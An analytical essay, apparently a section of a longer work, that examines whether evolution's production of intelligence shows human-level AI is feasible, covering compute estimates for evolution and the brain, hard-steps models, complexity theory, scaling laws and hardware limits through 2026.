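Guerzhoy's point that the Earth has already produced creatures that use language belongs to a long line of arguments from evolution. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, compared intelligence with flight in the 1970s. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. In premises, the argument runs:

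1. Natural selection, a blind process with finite resources, produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for such a process.
3. Engineers can search for intelligent systems at least as well as natural selection can.
4. Therefore it is feasible for engineers to produce human-level intelligence.

The first premise is not in dispute here. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the others. It points out that evidence for the third premise has to come from somewhere other than evolution, and that anyone with enough faith in engineers would not need the argument at all. It also distinguishes two ways of using the argument. Engineers might rerun something like natural selection on computers, in which case the question is how much computation that would take. Or they might treat evolution's success only as a sign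 that the problem is manageable, and solve it some other way.

### Evolution did not try every genome

The human genome has about 3 billion bases, each one of four chemicals, so there are 2^(6 × 10^9) possible sequences, a number with about 1.8 billion digits. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. The lower figure must be too small, since about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today. But even if 10^40 creatures each had a different genome, there would have been only about as many genomes as there are possible sequences of 66 bases, and a million times as many creatures would raise that to only 76 bases.

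The number of possible genomes does not by itself show how hard intelligence is to find, because a great many of them might produce an intelligent animal. If one random sequence in 10^30 did so, blind sampling would have been enough. As far as anyone knows, though, random DNA practically never produces a working organism. Natural selection avoids the need for blind sampling by keeping partial successes. A genome that makes an animal slightly better at surviving and reproducing leaves more copies of itself, with small changes, and the next trials start from those copies.

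Evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, even though it was not an exhaustive search. Shulman and Bostrom describe two extremes. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and intelligent life evolves on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, there is no smooth path, and intelligent life evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

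### How much computation evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computation needed to simulate every neuron in the history of life. They assume 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, the number in a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24. They multiply this by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons active for a billion years. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP to simulate one neuron for one second, and a realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million. More detailed models add three or four orders of magnitude, while models that treat groups of neurons together subtract two or three.

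They conclude that a computer would need 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second to finish in a year, though their stated inputs give about 10^34 at the low end. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16, and they doubted that even a century of progress at the usual rate would close the gap.

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made a simpler estimate in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. Sempere (2022) quotes it in full in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed about 10^25 FLOP per second. The first neurons appeared roughly 10^16 seconds ago, so the total since then is about 10^41 FLOP.

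The largest training runs so far have used very roughly 10^27 FLOP, which is 100 trillion times less than 10^41. Physics would easily allow 10^41 operations, which Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could perform in less than a billionth of a second. With chips like today's, which need roughly 10^-12 joules per operation, the same computation would take nearly a billion years of the world's electricity, or about four minutes of the Sun's total output.

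Cotra's figure may be much too low, because a simulation of evolution would also have to compute the world its animals live in. Sempere compares this to training AlphaGo, where the program has to keep track of the Go board as well as run the network. He could not say how detailed the simulated world must be. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, while weather services have ordered supercomputers capable of 6 × 10^16 FLOP per second to simulate just the atmosphere. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists other people's estimates, including one of 10^60 FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule.

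Ahuja and Schmidt, who wrote that review, instead estimated an upper bound on the total. They took the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and assumed that life turned it into computation as efficiently as a human brain or body does. This gave upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP. They call their work a draft, and the bounds are hard to reproduce. A brain uses about 20 watts, and Cotra estimates that it performs 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, all the sunlight that has reached the Earth since the first neurons would power about 10^47 FLOP.

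Treating every cell as a computer gives a much larger count. In a 2018 paper quoted in Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the biosphere's potential computing power at 10^39 operations per second if cells read all of its DNA at typical rates. Over four billion years, that comes to about 10^56 operations.

| What the estimate covers | Operations | Switches the same number could test |
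|---|---|---|
| All nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 | 136 |
| All neurons for a billion years (Shulman and Bostrom's published range) | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 | 127 to 171 |
| All reading of DNA for four billion years (from Yampolskiy's rate) | 10^56 | 186 |
| The whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10^60 | 199 |

None of these totals would get an exhaustive search past 200 yes-or-no choices, and the genome contains six billion.

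There are also good reasons to think that engineers would need far less computation than the table suggests. Natural selection did not favor intelligence for its own sake. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and it is of little use to an animal that is likely to be eaten young. Much of selection acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites and the chemistry by which cells store energy, which engineers can replace with an electricity supply. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but say they have no good way to choose between these numbers. They also expect a simplified environment, designed to reward reasoning, to work better than a faithful copy of nature.

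David Wolpert, who helped prove the no-free-lunch theorems for search, doubts that difficulty of design explains why high intelligence was slow to appear. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, observes that vision, hearing and immune defence are very complicated, yet they are common among animals and none took a billion years to evolve. He prefers the explanation that the disadvantages of intelligence usually outweigh its benefits to an animal. The high energy consumption of brains is consistent with this, but it does not show that intelligence was easy to evolve, because a trait can both use a lot of energy and be hard to evolve.

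A large enough computer would not be sufficient. *Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* objects that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible designs that contains an intelligent one and can be searched efficiently. Evolution had such a set in genomes and the chemistry that turns them into bodies. Without something comparable, an engineer could use 10^41 FLOP testing designs and never find an intelligent one. This weakens the case for treating 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound on the computation needed, as many people do.

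Few forecasters expect AI to need as much computation as evolution used. Cotra gave the evolutionary figure a weight of only 10 per cent. Her central forecast, AGI in the 2050s, rested mostly on smaller figures. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that forecast now looks too late.

### Would we notice if it had been luck?

All these estimates count only what happened on one planet. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, a fair simulation would have to include all the planets where it didn't evolve, and no computer could run it. Yet, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet whether the odds were one in ten or one in 10^1000.

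How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, a person should favour theories on which more observers exist. Someone who starts out undecided between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence should then consider Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as likely, because it would produce that many more people in our position. Shulman and Bostrom note that a factor this large would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. They also note that the assumption makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if there was any chance of it. Many people take that as a reason to distrust the assumption.

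The main alternative is the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which a person should reason as if picked at random from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings. Every member of that group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence is not evidence of how likely intelligence is to evolve. We can still learn from anything that observers did not have to see, such as echolocation, which human intelligence does not require. If we had thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent of planets with observers or on all of them, finding it on Earth would make the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

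The same reasoning applies to clever animals outside our line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated from our line about 100 million years ago and compare well with apes in intelligence. Observer selection guarantees that our ancestors got past every necessary obstacle once, but it does not explain why octopuses and crows got so far as well.

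Shulman and Bostrom caution that octopus brains may work in a way that cannot be extended to human abilities, just as a chess program cannot be extended to write novels. They add that the worm may already have had the features that were unlikely to evolve. It had neurons, which seem to have evolved only once, and perhaps some obscure genetic mechanism that all its intelligent descendants needed. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but they all depend on light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. And no other living animal has reached human-level intelligence. In slides, Shulman reduces the explanations to three possibilities: human intelligence evolves fairly easily, the last stretch from crow or chimpanzee intelligence to human intelligence was hard, or the worm's nervous system was unusually easy to extend.

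### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared after a large part of the Earth's habitable lifetime had passed. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it typically takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, the few successes will come late, as ours did. The typical time would match the lifetime of a star only by coincidence, so Carter concluded that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve on any given planet. He attributed this to one or two "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the time available.

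The economist Robin Hanson explained the consequences with locks. Suppose someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone who tries will fail. Among the rare people who succeed, the three hardest locks each take about the same time on average, because anyone who took too long on one of them ran out of time. The same would be true of a lock that takes a million years on average. The times in a successful attempt therefore give some idea of how many hard steps there were, but almost no information about how hard they were.

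If there are n hard steps, each with a small constant chance per year, the chance of completing them all by time t grows as t^n. Of all the planets that succeed within 5.6 billion years, a share of about

(4.5/5.6)^n

will have succeeded within 4.5 billion years, as the Earth did. For seven steps this is about a fifth. For 100 steps it is about one in 3 billion. So our early arrival, with a billion years or so to spare, makes it very unlikely that evolution was lucky hundreds of times over. The model also implies that at most one hard step is likely to have happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. It says nothing against a handful of steps that were each astronomically improbable.

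In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. People think these were improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues suggest other reasons for that, including that earlier or later examples may have died out without a trace. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* independently turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis only about 100 million years ago. Biologists had long thought that only the ancestor of plants and algae had done this. Just three such species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years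 earlier, nobody would have found out.

An evolutionary innovation may also prevent itself from arising a second time. Once one kind of organism fills a niche, newcomers have no room, and some innovations destroy the conditions that produced them. Life probably needed an atmosphere without oxygen to get started, and then filled that atmosphere with oxygen. Humans may have done something similar by driving out other tool-using hominins.

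Mills and colleagues also propose an answer to Carter's timing puzzle. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and fires need nearly 90 per cent of it. The atmosphere did not reliably reach such levels until about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of the Earth's history had passed. Intelligence may therefore have evolved late because there was too little oxygen before then, and it may have evolved quickly once there was enough. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they accept that the rise of oxygen could itself have been a lucky event. But that kind of luck would not make intelligence harder to engineer. Only the last of their five candidate hard steps is directly about intelligence, although the origin of animals includes the origin of neurons.

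### Kosoy's hard module

In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Vanessa Kosoy makes the most direct attempt to connect observer selection to complexity theory. She suspects that any intelligent program has a high Kt, which measures how long a universal search would take to find it. If so, evolution had too few resources to find one except by luck.

Under the hard-steps model, a hard step should not come right at the end, but human intelligence seems to have developed very recently. Kosoy therefore supposes that this intelligence has an easy part, which natural selection could improve gradually, and a hard part, which contains most of the complexity and appeared all at once in an ancestor resembling a chimpanzee. On this view, selection then quickly adapted the easy part to use the hard part, which engineers cannot invent and would have to copy from the brain.

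Some arithmetic shows how much luck this could require. If about 30,000 of our ancestors were alive at a time, then around 10^10 lived in the 6 million years after the split from chimpanzees. That many trials are enough to get about 33 yes-or-no choices right by chance. A hard part that needed 1,000 specific choices, with no benefit from getting only some right, would have appeared with a probability of about 1 in 10^291. Observer selection makes it possible to believe in luck on this scale, but it is not evidence that such luck occurred.

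A commenter under the post pointed to evidence against it. If going from worm to chimpanzee was easy and going from chimpanzee to human was nearly impossible, engineers should have matched chimpanzees long before they matched people at anything distinctively human. Instead, computers beat people at chess when they still could not find their way through a forest. Kosoy replied that those were narrow tasks, and that machines failed where creativity was necessary, as in proving theorems. That was reasonable at the time, but AI systems have since found and proved new mathematical results, and nobody designed them by copying a brain.

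Kosoy could answer that these systems learned from human writing, which is a way of copying what brains do without looking inside them. If so, her conjecture may hold for a search that starts from nothing without being an obstacle to training on human data. Kosoy later called her treatment of observer selection "unforgivably oversimplified", though she expected a better analysis to support her conclusion.

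### What complexity theory says about natural selection

Leslie Valiant, who founded the theory of learning from examples, extended it to evolution in 2009. In his model, an organism has a rule for responding to its surroundings, such as "flee if it is large and moving". Each generation tries small variations on the rule and keeps those that do better on average over the situations the organism meets. A class of rules is evolvable if a population of polynomial size reliably gets close to the best rule within a polynomial number of generations.

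Valiant showed that rules requiring several conditions to hold at once are evolvable in this sense if all combinations of conditions are equally common. Parity is not evolvable, for much the same reason that it is hard to learn by gradient descent.

This is a limit on what blind processes can achieve. But Valiant also proved that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples whatever is evolvable, since a learner can estimate the same average scores for itself. If natural selection could reliably produce the rules that make people intelligent, an efficient learner with the same information could find them too. The theorem does not cover a result that evolution reached by a fluke.

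In *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), Artem Kaznatcheev found that evolution may be unable to reach even a local peak, meaning a genome that no single mutation could improve. Biologists had usually assumed that populations reach such peaks quickly. For example, three genes with two versions each could form eight genomes whose fitness rises in the order 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each genome differs from the next by one mutation. A population that starts at 000 and always takes the smallest improvement available will pass through all eight to reach the peak at 100, although it started only one mutation away. With n genes, a path like this has 2^n genomes.

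A population that took bigger improvements would avoid this problem, but Kaznatcheev showed that on other single-peaked landscapes, taking the best mutation or a random beneficial one also requires exponentially many steps. On some landscapes with many peaks, no evolutionary process can find any peak quickly, assuming a standard conjecture related to P ≠ NP.

Kaznatcheev's result rules out perfect designs on hard fitness landscapes but allows good ones, so it does little to weaken the evolutionary argument, which never required brains to be at a fitness peak. On a hard landscape, a population can keep improving for as long as life lasts. Kaznatcheev uses this to explain why bacteria in long laboratory experiments keep getting fitter after tens of thousands of generations.

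In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), Rich, Blokpoel, van Rooij and colleagues discuss theories that explain how people think quickly by saying that evolution equipped them with suitable shortcuts. One of these, the adaptive toolbox, holds that people have a collection of simple heuristics, each suited to some kind of situation. They argue that such theories only move the difficulty from thinking to evolution. Using the toolbox may be easy, but finding one that suits a given environment is also intractable, so the theories still need to explain how evolution found it.

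They are right that "evolution did it" does not explain why a problem was feasible. But their result concerns a process that has to find a suitable toolbox for any environment someone might specify. Natural selection worked in one world, with its own regularities, and many of the toolboxes it produced were poor. Guerzhoy makes the same objection to the Ingenia Theorem, which concerns learning instead of evolution. Neither side can yet say which regularities made the task possible.

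### Why people do not evolve software

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy asked why programmers have not used blind variation and selection to produce a word processor, if the same process can produce a brain. Mind Matters quotes his finding of a "complete absence of success in evolving nontrivial software from scratch and without human assistance". Results that others had described as competitive with human work turned out to be improvements to existing designs. Most of the progress seemed to come from faster computers covering more of the search space, much as would happen with random search.

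One explanation he considers is that software has no path of small improvements for selection to follow, because a single wrong character usually stops a program from running. Most mutations in animals, by contrast, do little or no harm. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, points out that programmers usually fix in advance how a genome describes a design, how to vary it and what counts as success, whereas in nature all three evolved too. DNA describes a process of growth instead of listing the parts of the body, and in early experiments with neural networks, using this kind of indirect description solved harder problems much faster. Hannun suggests starting a simulated evolution from something like the first simple multicellular organisms, which would skip most of the three billion years that evolution took to produce them.

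Lack of computing power is a simpler explanation for why intelligence has not evolved in a laboratory, and Yampolskiy takes it seriously. By his figures, the biosphere has 10^22 times the processing power of a leading supercomputer of the 2010s. Nobody has run an experiment remotely comparable to natural evolution, so the lack of a laboratory result is weak evidence that intelligence needed a miracle to evolve.

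AlphaEvolve has since evolved programs of hundreds of lines, but only by starting from a working program and letting a language model suggest the changes. Yampolskiy was writing about evolution from scratch, so this result does not contradict him. It does suggest that the problem was the quality of the mutations, because selection works well on code once most of the proposed changes make sense.

Yampolskiy's evidence counts heavily against the plan to rerun evolution on a computer, which Shulman and Bostrom had already judged doubtful. It has less bearing on whether engineers can find intelligence by other means. Unlike program code, the networks behind today's AI systems can be improved gradually, because a small change to a weight makes a small change to the output. Backpropagation also shows which small changes will help, information that was never available to natural selection.

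## The computing power that human-level AI needs, and what can be built

Backpropagation has to run on chips that people can make, power and pay for, and those chips fall far short of the physical limits of computation. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, which would operate at those limits, could rerun evolution in an instant, but companies have to use ordinary processors. Estimates of how much computation human-level AI needs usually start with the brain, because it certainly has human-level intelligence.

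### How much the brain computes

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how fast a computer must be to perform tasks as well as the brain.

He relies most on counting signals. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. So about 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second to reproduce them all.

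Another method takes the computation an existing program needs to do the job of one part of the brain, and scales it up to the whole brain. Suppose an image classifier that uses 10^10 FLOP per image could do everything that 1 per cent of the brain does by processing ten images a second. Matching the whole brain would then take about 10^13 FLOP per second. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, partly because nobody is sure what the visual cortex does besides classifying images.

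By Landauer's principle, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second at body temperature. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain. Carlsmith does not think this argument is airtight, but he doubts that the true requirement is higher. He only briefly mentions the remaining method, which uses the rate at which the brain moves information.

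Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer needs more than 10^21. Neuroscientists have no consensus on how much is needed. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

Critics who favour higher numbers point out that a neuron may do much more than add up signals. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. A realistic electrical model of one neuron takes 1.2 million FLOP per second, so simulating the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 10^17 FLOP per second, and more detailed models would take far more. But these estimates are for simulating a brain. A program that does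 the same tasks in a different way might need far less computing power, so none of them is a minimum for human-level AI.

### A lifetime of computation

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 30. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, or 500 times the brain's total. This is the largest published estimate for a training run.

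The table compares this run with other estimates of the brain's speed. The last column uses Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranked as the largest operational AI data centre in September 2026, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. If its chips need 10^-12 joules per operation and do useful work a fifth of the time, the data centre performs about 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second.

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4's training | Time on Colossus 2 |
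|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 1/50,000 | under a minute |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 1/500 | about 80 minutes |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 1/5 | about 6 days |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 2,000 times as much | about 160 years |

Engineers already have the hardware to match the computation a brain does in a lifetime, unless the brain's speed is well above Carlsmith's main range. In 2020, a set of ten graphics processors (GPUs) costing about $100,000 could perform 10^15 FLOP per second, and the Fugaku supercomputer was 400 times as fast. Neither could do what a person does, because nobody had the right program.

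A computer needs memory as well as speed. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, whose computer could not store the 10,000 terabytes needed for the strengths of all the synapses, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

Training a system takes far more computation than running it. The image classifier ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify an image, but training it took about 10^19. The lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP may be a poor guide to the computation needed for training, because it leaves out the work that evolution did before birth and applies only if engineers can find a learning method as efficient as the brain's. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day encounters about 330 million words in 30 years, while engineers train language models on trillions.

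### What a lower error costs

Engineers have measured how quickly language models improve with more computation. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that performance "improves smoothly" with more parameters, data and compute, in a passage that the London Review of Books quotes. Such relationships are known as scaling laws. The best-known one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla:

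L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can always predict the next word. The other two terms are the reducible error, which comes from having too few parameters and too little data.

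Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. A loss of L corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of e^-L, which is about 14 per cent for Chinchilla and 18 per cent for a perfect predictor.

Halving the reducible error takes roughly 50 to 90 times as much computation. Halving both terms takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters and 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as much data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the computation rises by a factor of 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 and got exponents of about 0.348 and 0.366, which lower the factor to about 49.

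This growth is steep but polynomial. Dividing the reducible error by k takes about k^5.6 to k^6.5 times as much computation, whereas each switch added to the lock doubles the work. The computation does grow exponentially with the number of times the error is halved, though. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar point in 2025 when he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Whether the growth looks manageable depends on how much each halving improves the model's ability, which the formula doesn't show.

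Data may run out before computation does. Cutting Chinchilla's reducible error to a tenth would take between 760 trillion and 5,200 trillion tokens, depending on the fit. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that all public human text is about 300 trillion tokens. Engineers can reuse text or have models generate more, but it does not follow from the formula that this works as well as new human text.

### Whether scaling can make models reliable

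In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) argue that scaling can never make language models reliable enough for science. They start from OpenAI's 2020 power-law fits to the whole loss, which have exponents between 0.05 and 0.095, and round up to 0.1. At that exponent, cutting the error to a tenth would take 10^10 times the resources. At 0.05, the exponent for computation, it would take 10^20 times the computation. Monte Carlo simulation, which scientists already consider slow to converge, has an exponent of 1/2 and needs only 100 times the resources for the same improvement.

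If these numbers apply, the sceptics can base their case on energy use, with little need for complexity theory. Even with the more generous exponent, a training run 10^10 times the size of Grok 4's would, on today's chips, use as much electricity as the world uses in about 44,000 years.

But the calculation treats the loss as an error, which Coveney and Succi themselves call "not entirely correct". Much of the loss comes from text being unpredictable. Failing to predict whether a stranger's next word will be "big" or "large" is not a mistake that matters to science. The Chinchilla formula separates out the part of the loss that no model can remove. By that formula, cutting the remaining loss to a tenth takes between 400,000 and 3 million times as much computation, which is still far too much for scaling alone to be a sensible route to reliability.

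Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) reply in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* that allowing for a floor makes no difference. They write the loss as p + (1 − p)/N^(1/3), where p is the floor and N measures the resources. Once N is much larger than ((1 − p)/p)³, which is only 729 if p is 0.1, most of the loss is floor, and further scaling hardly reduces it. The algebra is correct, but they measure progress by the total loss, which includes the floor that nobody can remove. By this measure, a model that had almost reached the floor would have an exponent close to zero, however good its predictions were.

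They also offer a theoretical reason for small exponents, from Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. Suppose the data vary in d independent ways, filling a d-dimensional cube, and a model divides this cube into N small cubes and fits a flat surface in each. The small cubes have sides of length N^(-1/d). For a smooth function, the squared error shrinks as the fourth power of that length, or N^(-4/d). With d around 100, their rough figure for language models, the exponent would be 0.04.

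Succi and colleagues conclude that any data with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1. This does not follow, because they introduce 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions, as a lower bound on the exponent, so the real exponent can be higher. Chinchilla's exponent for parameters, 0.34, is more than eight times the value they would predict.

A better objection to the whole calculation is that engineers can reduce mistakes in other ways. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten and a program can check its answers, the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is about 0.5 per cent. Making failure ten times less likely takes 22 more attempts, not 10^10 times the computation. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why progress is slower across a set of problems. A few problems have a tiny chance of success on each attempt, and they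 account for most of the remaining failures. Repeated attempts also help little when answers are hard to check.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that every task has a maximum reliability that no model of any size can exceed, and that generating text one token at a time lowers it further because errors compound. If each of 1,000 steps were right 99.9 per cent of the time and every error were fatal, only 37 per cent of attempts would succeed. However, a model that checks its work can recover from some errors. A ceiling that applies to every architecture would presumably also apply to a person with the same information, so it does not show that machines must stay below human level.

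Coveney and Succi's main example of diminishing returns is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI improved mostly by making it larger. They acknowledge that reasoning models such as o3 work differently. Most of the later gains in mathematics, including those on FrontierMath, came from reasoning models, so the small exponents for text prediction were a poor guide to what those models would achieve.

### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of chips

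Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, bases his argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) on hardware. He begins with data movement. A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and as transistors shrink, the efficiency of arithmetic improves faster than that of data movement. Chip designers can add more arithmetic units, but they will sit idle if memory cannot supply them with numbers fast enough.

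Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and read 4 × 10^12 parameters a second from memory. To generate a token for one user, it reads each of the model's parameters once and performs one multiplication and one addition with it. The chip therefore performs 8 × 10^12 operations a second, less than 1 per cent of its capacity. If it generates tokens for 125 users at once, it can read each parameter once, use it for all 125, and reach full speed.

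Dettmers claims that GPUs stopped improving in performance for their cost around 2018. Since then, in his view, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as faster memory, special units for multiplying matrices, and less precise numbers. They have cut precision from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. A 4-bit number can take 16 values and a 2-bit number only four, so little precision is left to cut. He expects the gains from connecting chips more efficiently to run out in 2026 or 2027.

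Better chips used to offset the exponential cost of scaling. Dettmers argues that without them companies have to pay the full cost, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling". He also requires AGI to do physical work, and thinks that data for training robots are too expensive to collect. The dispute here is only about intellectual tasks, so his doubts about robots do not affect it. He does think current AI is useful, and wrote in January 2026 that AI agents should produce more than 90 per cent of code and text.

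Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, published a reply a week later. He is also a vice-president of Together AI, which sells computing power for AI and so has a commercial interest in his conclusion. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' capacity, and that systems serving finished models to users often use less than 10 per cent. He also argues that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, before companies had finished building clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips. The two men later debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

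The Information reports that xAI was using only about 11 per cent of the capacity of its roughly 500,000 GPUs, according to a person who saw an internal memo.

But unused capacity does not refute Dettmers, because waiting for data is one reason it goes unused. Using it all would be another one-time gain. Raising the share in use from 20 to 100 per cent, which nobody expects to achieve, would give five times as much computation and cut the reducible error by about a quarter. Fu is right that hardware was not yet at its limit, but his figures don't show that scaling can continue for long.

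### How much scaling is left

Chips are still some way from their physical limits. Today's chips use hundreds of millions of times the minimum energy for erasing one bit per operation, although each operation involves many erasures. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that chips built with the usual technology could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. Their calculation includes the energy to send signals along a chip's wires, so it covers part of Dettmers's concern about moving data. It leaves out manufacturing costs, and performance for a given price could stall much sooner.

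Electricity sets a more practical limit. At 10^-12 joules per operation, all the world's electricity for a year would allow about 10^32 FLOP, about 200,000 times as much as was used to train Grok 4. By the Chinchilla formula, that increase would halve the reducible error about three times. Chips 200 times more efficient would allow a little more than one further halving.

In 100 days, the Colossus 2 data centre could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly three times Grok 4's training compute. Halving Grok 4's reducible error by scale alone would take between 15 and 26 such data centres running for the same 100 days. They would use less than 1 per cent of the world's electricity during that time, so this is physically possible, but few companies could pay for it.

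Scaling by size alone therefore has only a few halvings left, whether or not Dettmers is right about the date. His conclusion about AGI also assumes that engineers cannot find much better ways to use the same computation. He defends this assumption by saying that the transformer is close to physically optimal, meaning that it moves and combines information efficiently on a chip. But a design can do that and still need far more examples than a person does.

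### What AI systems could do in 2026

AI progress did not slow in 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It should have slowed if it had depended on scaling and scaling was nearly over. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with 14 or 15 a year since 2024. However, the index can rise for reasons other than scaling, so it could keep rising even if larger training runs had stopped helping.

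Between August and October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that figure very uncertain.

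METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months, which contradicts Dettmers's timetable. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that the case for acceleration depends on unreleased models. Someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump.

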